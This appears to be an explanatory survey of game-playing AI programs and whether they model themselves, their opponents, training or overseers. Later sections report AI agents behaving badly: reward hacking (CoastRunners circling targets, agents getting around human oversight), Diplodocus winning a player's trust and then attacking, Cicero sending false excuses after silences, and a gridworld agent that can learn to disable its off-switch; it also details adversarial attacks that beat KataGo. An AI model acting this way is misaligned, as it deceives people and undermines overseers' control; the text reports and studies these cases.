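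The network still used look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. A probe identified the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and disabling the attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had found made the correct move less likely. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68% of cases the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

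Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to favor safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new successes and 129 new failures. The causal tests covered only one version of Leela and do not show how the network implements the preference.

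The full program can recover from the error. The search that Leela uses in training gave the correct move 93% of the visits on average. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy output's top move. The policy and value outputs of a single network can therefore rank moves differently.

In a forgotten puzzle, the network represents the third move of a line that it will not enter, so the representation is not a forecast of what Leela will actually do. It could still be a forecast of what Leela would do after the right first move, because the study kept only puzzles where Leela would then play the rest of the line correctly. However, "a good continuation" describes the content at least as well as "what Leela will play".

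These findings also make it harder to judge from behaviour alone what an agent represents. One cannot tell from Leela's final move that an earlier layer had found the solution. A network could also hold other information that its behaviour doesn't reveal, including information about the agent itself.

### What MuZero's learned model gets right and wrong

MuZero's learned model is least reliable for actions the agent rarely takes, so its estimates may not show when another strategy is better than the agent's current one. To test this, He and colleagues took models from early in training and used them to estimate the rewards of policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in the pole-balancing and spacecraft tasks. The effect was less clear in the Atari game Breakout, possibly because the test there looked only five steps ahead instead of ten. A deeper search of the model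 won't help find a better strategy if the model's estimates for that strategy are wrong.

He and colleagues also measured how much planning with the learned model improved on the policy output alone, using simulated play in place of the value output. With enough simulations, planning helped in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though much less than planning with a perfect simulator did. In Breakout, planning with the learned model never did better than the policy output. They suggest that the learned model may help mostly by giving MuZero a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and less by finding new plans.

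Guei and colleagues are more positive about planning. They trained small MuZero agents on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. An additional network, called a decoder, turned the hidden states back into boards or screens. The decoded boards remained accurate for a few steps but were blurry after twenty. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts were often blurred or missing.

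In Gomoku, the search also explored impossible positions, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after a win. The decoded boards became blurry in these positions, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. This helps explain why MuZero can play well even though its search does not recognise when a game is over.

The search corrects some of the model's errors by averaging its predictions. If the true value of a position is 0.5 and four predictions along a line are 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, each is wrong by 0.2 or 0.3, but their average is exactly right. In Go, the predictions erred in both directions like this, and averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, the errors stayed within a limited range but tended to go in one direction, so averaging made little difference.

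More search therefore helps only if the model is good enough. The Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with more simulations, while the Pong agent played equally well with any number. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell after several thousand simulations, probably because the errors accumulated. These results are compatible with the less favourable ones of He and colleagues, who tested no board games.

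In this experiment, Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the MuZero agent, so training favored hidden states that kept enough information to reconstruct the board. An ordinary MuZero, trained without the decoder, might keep less. The decoder also outputs only boards and screens, so it cannot show whether the hidden states represent anything else.

### A network that represents its players

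In self-play, both sides use the same network, so a description of the players would hardly improve the network's predictions. It would help more with human game records, because a beginner and an expert often play different moves in the same position. Their earlier moves are evidence of their skill.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the written moves of 16 million human games from Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could still read the contents of each square from the larger model's activations with 99.6% accuracy.

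The game records given to the models did not include the players' ratings. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. Since the probe on the random network did this well, much of the evidence about skill must be easy to extract from the moves, and training accounts only for the difference between the two figures. In a harder test, predicting the exact rating, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the random network.

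Karvonen then changed the model's play by adding a "skill vector" to its activations or subtracting it. The vector came either from the probe or from the difference between average activations in games by strong and weak players. These are the larger model's win rates over 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, which has a rating of roughly 1,300:

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
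|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row suggests how the model uses its estimate. Twenty random moves look like very weak play, so the most likely continuation is more weak play. Adding the skill vector counteracts this and raises the model's win rate by a factor of 2.6. When the model plays a game itself, half the moves in the record are its own, so its estimate partly reflects the quality of its own play, although nothing in the record identifies those moves as the model's.

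Later networks that imitate people receive a rating directly. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, which blends a learned vector for weak play with one for strong play. A rating of 2,000 gives a mixture of 60% weak and 40% strong. A representation of skill in Maia-3 is to be expected, since its designers put the rating into the input.

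*Playing Dumb* (2026) examined how much a skill setting changes the rest of such a network. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate at the skill level they were trained on and still above 95% at other levels. Information about the board is thus almost as easy to read when the network imitates a weak player, and the setting seems to change mainly how the network uses it.

Karvonen's models were far weaker than AlphaZero, yet they represented the players' strength. This suggests that training data, more than playing strength, determines whether a network represents players. The comparison isn't controlled, because Karvonen's models were trained to predict moves written as text, whereas AlphaZero takes the board position as input and is trained to win. McGrath and colleagues also did not probe AlphaZero for players' ratings, although the positions they used came from human games.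 A cleaner experiment would train one network design separately on games between equal players and on games between unequal players, then run the same probe on both networks.

### Training and overseers

None of these studies tested whether a game-playing network represents its training, its developers or its overseers. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function of the network's input, which for AlphaZero is a chess position. This definition excludes any fact that cannot be computed from the position.

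A probe cannot show whether a network represents a fact that never varies, such as which company trained the network. Probes learn by comparing cases with different labels. If every label is 1, the probe can set all its weights to zero and its constant to 1, and it will be perfectly accurate on any network, including one with random weights. Researchers could instead fit a probe to distinguish the activations of two networks trained at different companies. This would probably work, because separately trained networks differ in many ways, but it would not show that either network represents where it came from.

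Some facts vary but leave no trace in a network's input, such as whether an engineer is watching the game. Researchers don't need a probe to show that the network's activations contain no information about these facts, because with fixed weights the activations depend only on the input.

McGrath and colleagues warn that even a successful probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. If the engineer watched only games with a certain opening, a probe for "being watched" would succeed by detecting the opening. Patching has a similar problem, because many facts about a position can't be changed independently. For example, an experimenter can't move a pinned queen off the line of the pin without exposing its king to check.

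AlphaZero's network receives the move count, so it could have learned the effect of the limit on game length, which was 512 half-moves in the version that McGrath and colleagues studied. To test this, researchers could take a winning position, raise the move count to just below 512 and see whether the value output falls towards a draw.

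## Results against human players and other programs

A program's inputs limit what it can represent, and its match results show how well it plays within those limits. Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human, and drew the other 72. MuZero later matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go.

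In chess, shogi and Go, both players can see the whole position. The more recent results come from games with hidden information, in which players can bluff and every move may reveal some of what a player knows. These games look harder for a program without a self-model, because bluffing well seems to require some idea of how one's own play looks to others.

### Ataraxos at Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag. A player can see where the opponent's pieces stand but learns a piece's type only when that piece fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

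Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, tested their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and topped the rankings for more than 600 weeks. They also tested a version for Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side, against three of the four top-ranked Barrage players.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
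|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Stratego | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Barrage, without search | Axel Hangg (ranked 4th) | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Barrage, without search | Sébastien Crot (ranked 3rd) | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Barrage, without search | Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Barrage, with search | Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | 31 | 14 | 5 |

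The conditions of the main match favoured Niemeijer. He had three weeks for the 20 games and could prepare between them. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, so any weakness he found in one game would still be there in the next. The team paid him $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Such conditions also mattered for an earlier program, DeepMind's DeepNash, which won 42 of 50 Stratego games on the website Gravon in 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, most strong players had left the site by then, and the remaining ones did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and Niemeijer was among the players who beat it.

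Ataraxos learned entirely from self-play, which can cycle through the same strategies without improving when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns to beat its previous version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The team damped such cycles by penalising play that strayed too far from random, and gradually reduced both the penalty and the size of each update. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. The team estimates that training DeepNash would have cost at least $3 million at 2025 prices.

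Before each move in a match, a "belief network" makes many guesses at the opponent's hidden pieces. For each guess, Ataraxos plays out the candidate moves, using its own move network for both sides, and shifts probability towards the moves that turned out well. The belief network learned from self-play games, so it estimates which pieces Ataraxos would probably have in those places if it had made the opponent's moves. Like AlphaZero, Ataraxos uses itself as its model of the opponent.

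The program plays worse when it relies too heavily on that model. A penalty in the search normally keeps the final choice close to the move network's first preference. When the team removed this penalty, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it had without any search. The team attributes the drop to the search exploiting quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share.

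Most of the move network's inputs describe the board and the history of the pieces, such as which ones have moved or threatened others. Twelve inputs give the probability that each enemy piece is of each type, assuming the opponent arranged and moved its pieces at random. Twelve more give the same probabilities for Ataraxos's own pieces, as the opponent would calculate them. For example, Bombs and Flags cannot move, so a piece that has moved has zero probability of being either. This second set is a rudimentary representation of how the program's position looks to its opponent, but it assumes random play and so takes no account of how Ataraxos chooses its moves.

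Two further inputs track how close a game is to a draw. One is the number of moves since the last battle, as a share of the number that ends the game in a draw. That limit was 100 moves in training but 200 on the website that hosted the match, so an input of 0.5 meant 50 moves without a battle in training and 100 against Niemeijer. The developers adapted the program to the new limit by rescaling this input. No input marks a game as practice or as a match against a champion, and the limit was constant in training, so the network had no reason to learn that it could change.

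### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's general on a grid. Armies grow over time, and both players move at once every half second. Players see only their own territory and the cells next to it, but a public scoreboard shows each side's land and troop totals.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered their agent in the game's public ranking for two months. The agent ran on a laptop and did not learn during that time. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings. Over a slightly longer period, it beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The second score is weaker evidence, because an agent no better than its opponent would do at least that well about 3% of the time. Some of the advantage may come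 from speed and precision, since a human has to make two decisions a second. Both matter less in Stratego, where players had fifteen minutes in reserve and three free seconds for each move.

The agent is a single network with about 15 million parameters and plays without search. Straka and colleagues trained it for seven days on four GPUs, always against its current self, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An untrained agent moving at random would almost never find the enemy general on a full-sized map, so training started with the two generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages.

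The inputs record what the agent can see, where it last saw enemy troops and how long ago, the turn number, and both sides' totals. No input records what the opponent has seen of the agent's territory, although the agent could infer some of this from the positions of nearby enemy cells.

The team also found that one of the network's 56 attention heads seemed to track the hidden enemy general. After the armies met but before the general was visible, this head's attention peaked on or next to the correct three-by-three block of cells on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for a random guess. The team did not test whether the agent's moves depend on this head. The finding suggests that the agent models its opponent's position, but provides no evidence of a corresponding model of how its own position looks.

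### Why a player can ignore what opponents know

A program can win at these games of bluff without modelling what its opponent knows about it because they are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random a third of the time will on average win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third, whatever the opponent does. Knowing this strategy therefore doesn't help the opponent. But if the player picks rock half of the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who knows this can exploit it by always playing paper, which on average wins half of the games and loses only a quarter.

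The safe proportions depend on the payoffs. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a game counts double if either player chooses scissors. Playing each move a third of the time is no longer safe, because an opponent who always plays rock loses one point to paper in a third of games but wins two points from scissors in another third, gaining an average of a third of a point per game. Every move breaks even on average against the safe mixture, which is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

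John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 generalises this to all finite two-player zero-sum games. It states that if both players choose as well as they can, the average result is the same whichever of them has to announce a strategy, including its probabilities, before the other chooses. A player therefore loses nothing by announcing the best strategy, and anyone who follows it can ignore what the opponent knows or believes about them.

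*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that a player who uses such a strategy in both positions cannot lose on average against anyone, but may not win much either. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit could win every game by playing paper.

This also explains how bluffing can arise without the program explicitly representing an observer. Players who faced Ataraxos said its pieces were hard to identify because of how it moved them. In self-play, a network that moved its strong pieces in a recognisable way would lose to a copy that had learned to recognise them, so training can remove the habit.

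The guarantee holds only for the exact minimax strategy, which trained programs approximate. A determined adversary can sometimes find where a program departs from that strategy, even if the program beats every human champion.

### How poker programs track their own apparent hand

A program can ignore its opponent's beliefs once it has a safe strategy, but tracking them can help it find one. In poker, the value of a bluff depends on how often the program bluffs. If it raised only with strong cards, every raise would reveal a strong hand, and if it raised with everything, a raise would reveal nothing about its cards. Search like AlphaZero's fails in poker because it assigns a single value to each position, regardless of how likely the player was to act the same way with other cards.

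Brown and colleagues' poker program ReBeL handles hidden cards by converting the game into one in which no player has private information. They illustrate this with a simple game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise. In a second version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, which takes 156 numbers. The referee then chooses an action using the probabilities announced for the card the player actually has, and everyone updates the 104 probabilities of each player holding each card. If everyone knows everyone's strategy, the two versions are strategically identical, and a program can search the second much as AlphaZero searches chess.

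Brown and colleagues call these shared probabilities, together with the visible history of the game, a public belief state. As a smaller example with invented numbers, suppose the program is equally likely to hold an ace or a king, and its strategy is to raise 90% of the time with the ace and 30% with the king. After a raise, an observer who knows this strategy should put the probability of an ace at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. ReBeL uses the 75% in its planning even though it can see its own card.

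This is a limited self-model, but it goes further than AlphaZero's policy output. It combines predictions of the program's own actions, including what it would have done with cards it does not hold, with what an observer could infer from them. The observer is idealised and knows the program's strategy, so ReBeL does not represent what a particular human opponent believes. The self-model also covers only cards and bets.

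ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, a leading professional, and won by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand (standard deviation 0.069). The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Libratus, an earlier program, had beaten Kim by 0.029 big blinds per hand and a group of four top professionals, including Kim, by 0.147.

ReBeL's search uses public beliefs, but agents for games with hidden information do not generally need them. They would be impractical in Stratego because the pieces can be arranged in so many ways, and Ataraxos plays the game without them. The Generals.io agent also has no public beliefs, and no search that could use them.

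### Diplomacy and the expectations of others

The minimax guarantee does not hold when a game has more than two players or when the players share some interests. In such games, a player does need to know what others expect. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are equally safe whether both keep left or both keep right. But a driver who has practised only with copies of themselves may have learned either habit, and will crash into somebody who learned the other.

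Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and need allies to make progress. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes DORA, an earlier Meta program that learned by self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the full version it played well only with copies of itself. An agent that practices only with its copies can settle on conventions that humans don't use. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an agent that learned to communicate this way would almost certainly not arrive at English.

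Their own program, Diplodocus, plays the version of the game in which players cannot exchange messages. It starts from a policy $\tau$ that imitates human players, and its planning balances good results against staying close to $\tau$:

$$\tilde{u}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here $u$ is the expected result of a policy $\pi$ against the other players' policies, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for departing. Suppose that humans in some position attack 20% of the time and support a neighbour 80% of the time, and that the expected result of attacking is 0.1 higher. The best policy attacks about 40% of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.1, but more than 99.9% of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.01.

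During planning, Diplodocus assumes that every player, including itself, has a $\lambda$ from a known range, but it uses a low $\lambda$ to choose its own move. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the other players don't know the agent's "true type". The design therefore represents how others expect Diplodocus to play separately from how it really plays. AlphaZero and the Generals.io agent don't make this distinction. The designers of Diplodocus included it because Diplomacy rewards coordination with people who have expectations about how others will play.

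In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous humans, two versions of Diplodocus had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

Meta's Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 games of an anonymous online league and reported the results in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It needed human data for both the conversation and the moves.

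Cicero's planner predicts what the players will do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. The language model then writes messages that fit the moves planned for Cicero and the recipient. Without this link, Cicero could offer France its support while ordering an attack on France. The planned move is a form of self-prediction that one component passes to another. It makes a message consistent with the plan at the time of writing, but Cicero can still break a promise if the planner later chooses a different move.

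None of this requires Cicero to represent that it is an AI or who runs it. But its language model had also learned from internet text, so the argument from AlphaZero's inputs does not rule out that it had picked up such facts. The league results do not settle the question, because Cicero could have reached a human-level score either way.

### The limits of match scores as evidence

The other programs' match results also cannot show whether they have models of themselves. A version of Ataraxos with detailed knowledge of its own training could have beaten Niemeijer by the same margin. The evidence that the real program lacks such knowledge comes from its inputs and training, and the match shows that it plays superhuman Stratego without it. These matches establish that situational awareness is unnecessary for this level of play, but not whether it would have helped, because none of them compared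 a program with an otherwise identical one that had a richer self-model.

Scores also depend on who the opponents are. Program A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls such games non-transitive. Researchers can instead measure how badly a strategy does against the opponent best able to beat it, but an exact calculation has to cover the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Stratego. Schmid adds that this measure is misleading on its own. A strong chess program with one losing line scores as badly as a program that always resigns.

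All of these programs also played games with fixed rules and a clear final result, and the self-play agents practised in simulators of the complete game. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded Generals.io games in their simulator, and it reproduced the owner and troop count of every cell on every turn. Few practical tasks allow such a check. Sokota and colleagues describe their method as promising only for problems where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

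In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise a related difficulty for programs that learn to write software by self-play. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might master every detail of the language, but would never learn what real software projects contain. Self-play explores the consequences of its rules, so knowledge that does not follow from those rules has to come from elsewhere.

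## Missed attacks and exploited rewards

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, yet it lost almost every game to an opponent that a beginner could beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained that opponent solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The lack of a self-model could explain these defeats, since a program with a model of its own weaknesses might avoid them, but this depends on how the attack works.

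### The cyclic attack

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained a new network, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's policy output to predict the opponent's replies, whereas AlphaZero uses its own. The team could run positions through KataGo's network but did not use its weights.

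An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so it started against an early version from KataGo's training. As it began to win, it played later versions, and then KataGo with deeper search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. Under the rules used in KataGo's training, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones are doomed. KataGo, playing without search, would pass as though the game were over, and the adversary would pass too and win on points. After KataGo's last move, its value output put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

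The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program and got a different attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and closes in. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's value output typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

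These are the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, and ten million steps take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. In ten positions where KataGo had its last chance to win, it found a winning move in none with 1,600 steps and in eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games against a stronger version of the adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion steps.

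Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a novice there.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned to carry out the attack without a computer by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on the Go server KGS against its top-ranked bot, a version of KataGo that somebody else had built. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. In a game against KataGo with 100,000 search steps per move, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

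The human version also carried over better to other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, another strong Go program, at 100,000 steps. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists six wins in nine games against it at 4,096 steps. The trained adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, and Leela Zero kept playing different ones.

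### Why the program misjudges rings

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. Information about whether a group is safe therefore spreads along the group one step at a time. If the group forms a ring, this information can return to where it started, and the network may then count the same empty points twice.

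Wu had tested this by editing positions and watching KataGo's prediction of who would own each point at the end of the game. The large errors appeared when an added connection closed a ring, not when he only surrounded a group or changed whether its neighbours would survive. Another user objected that this was guesswork about a black box, and Wu agreed that it wasn't proven.

Later evidence counts against part of the explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. With enough search, it played at the level of top humans, but it also misjudged rings. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays equal opponents that evaluate positions the same way may never have to learn that its rule for judging groups fails on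 rings.

### Defences

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include a small number of games that started with a cyclic attack under way, at first 0.08% of the total. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000.

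Tseng and colleagues tested two later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training. They also tried a second defence, an arms race of nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The vision transformer was the third. A newly trained adversary beat each of them:

| Defended program | Win rate at 4,096 steps | Win rate at 65,536 steps |
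|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The rates for May 2024 are higher than those for December 2023, but the two rows involve different adversaries, so the difference does not show that the extra training made KataGo weaker. Beating the KataGo versions took between 9% and 26% of the computing power used to train them.

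All the adversaries in the table still used rings, but they varied the ring's size and the shape of the group inside. These variations hardly matter to a person. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur can defend against them virtually every time by capturing the inner group. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, but could not reliably handle other kinds.

They also found an attack that does not use rings, which beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 steps. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. One of the network's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids, but KataGo still failed to take that information into account when it mattered. A program could likewise fail to take into account facts about itself, even if they were among its inputs.

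A newer design mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested it on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had provided. They estimated the attack's chance of success at 24%, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. That is a real improvement, but the games came from the old adversary, and KataGo's first defence had also worked well until Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary.

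### Strong play and perfect play

AlphaGo had a similar lapse in 2016, though its opponent had not been trained to cause one. In the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, the only game it lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed high for several moves after it had fallen behind.

A program can beat every human and still make errors like these, because it only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than they do. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on two games that a computer can solve exactly, to measure the gap between strong and perfect play. In 60 games of Connect Four, the agent chose a best move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in every game. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of these mistakes only delayed a victory, but others turned a won position into a drawn or lost one.

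In the other game, Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangle, and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner loses. On a square board, the first player has a simple winning strategy. They take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, then match each bite the opponent takes from one with an equal bite from the other. In sample games on square boards, the agent played every winning position correctly. Boards of 9×10 and 10×11 have no such simple strategy, and there the agent matched the solver on only 61% and 47% of moves.

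Kong and colleagues then added the solver's preferred moves to the training targets. The agent played perfectly in all 60 games on the 10×11 board and in 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board. In Connect Four, it improved to 85% but still made a mistake in every game. The agent made these gains from added information about the game, without needing any about itself.

Evenly matched programs can also differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that were closely matched against each other. Their results against an opponent trained to exploit them were 28 points apart, though this comes from only one training run per agent.

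### Whether a self-model would have helped

Better self-prediction would probably not have prevented KataGo's losses. The adversary predicted KataGo's moves with KataGo's own policy output, which KataGo's search also uses. KataGo misjudged the board, rating a ring of stones as safe when it was about to be captured. A better model of its opponent might have helped more, because KataGo searched as if the adversary would reply the way KataGo would, and KataGo does not play to capture rings.

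Situational awareness might have given the program a reason to be cautious. If it had known that it had practised only against itself, it could have inferred that its estimates were less reliable in positions that self-play rarely reaches. It could then have searched longer or chosen simpler positions when its opponent played strangely. But it still would not have known that rings were the problem, and longer search was only a partial remedy.

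Training on the relevant positions made more difference. In games decided by passing, the first adversary's value output near the end put its chance of winning at 98.6%, and it won 98.8% of them. KataGo's value output was almost completely wrong about the same games. Both programs used the same general type of network, but only the adversary had trained on games of this kind.

Remembering its defeats would also help a program, even if it had no model of itself as an AI. The bot on KGS kept losing to Pelrine in the same way because it did not learn between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while attackers are still looking for weaknesses. Such a program would need to record its games and learn from them, but it would not need to represent its developers or its training.

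Knowing about a weakness can do little to fix it, as KataGo's history shows. Wu recalled that the problem with rings first became known in about 2020 or 2021, and that he found the same misjudgement in other Go programs at the time. The developers therefore knew of the flaw before Wang and colleagues exploited it, and well over a year of training aimed at it had not removed it by May 2024. Even with an accurate description of its own flaw, KataGo would still have needed some way to turn that description into better moves.

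People can do this with rings, since a novice who hears about the trap can avoid it in the next game. But this depends on being able to apply a general description to a new position. The description is about Go, so a person can follow it without knowing anything about their own mind.

People also have blind spots, even though they have rich self-models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, several of which describe what experts had missed. Top poker players rarely bet far more than the pot, partly because they associated such bets with weak players, until Libratus used them very effectively in 2017. At the end of each day, its developers gave the professionals a record of every hand the program had held, and the professionals still lost.

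Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, is a clearer example of someone who knows about a weakness but doesn't correct it. He suspects that experienced players, including himself, would get better average results by adopting Diplodocus's opening for Germany. He still doesn't play it in full because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could otherwise do well in.

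These experiments don't prove that self-knowledge is useless against an attack. Like the matches against humans, they did not include an otherwise identical program with a richer self-model for comparison.

### Exploited rewards

An agent without a self-model can also do harm while succeeding at its task as specified. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the reward is badly chosen, and their example is a household robot that must minimise visible clutter and so hides things under tables. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but a bug or loophole in the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge.

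The best-known case of a badly chosen reward is an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to race, but they rewarded it for its score, and the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle around hitting the same few targets instead of finishing the race. It could learn that circling earned more points without representing what its designers wanted or that it was disappointing them.

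Dharna and colleagues' collection of 26 cases also includes an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game, which made it appear to have succeeded. In other cases, algorithms got around human oversight of physical manipulation tasks.

Some game agents behave in ways that look deceptive. Zijlstra describes a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home territories and then gave his units support that served no tactical purpose. He read this as an offer to cooperate and lowered his guard, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It is unclear from his account whether Diplodocus had already planned the attack when it gave the support. Either way, it gained his trust and benefited from breaking it, using only moves on the board.

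Cicero's messages to other players had to fit its plans, and a filter rejected messages that would hurt its position. If it planned to attack a player, every honest message about its plans could fail the filter, in which case it sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it had picked this up from human players, who often say such things after a silence. Players tended to believe the excuse, at least the first time. This design explains the silences whether or not Cicero's language model encoded the fact that it was an AI.

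### Off-switches in a simple grid

In the 2017 *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests, small agents moved around grids that contained simplified safety problems. One grid had an off-switch that an agent could learn to disable.

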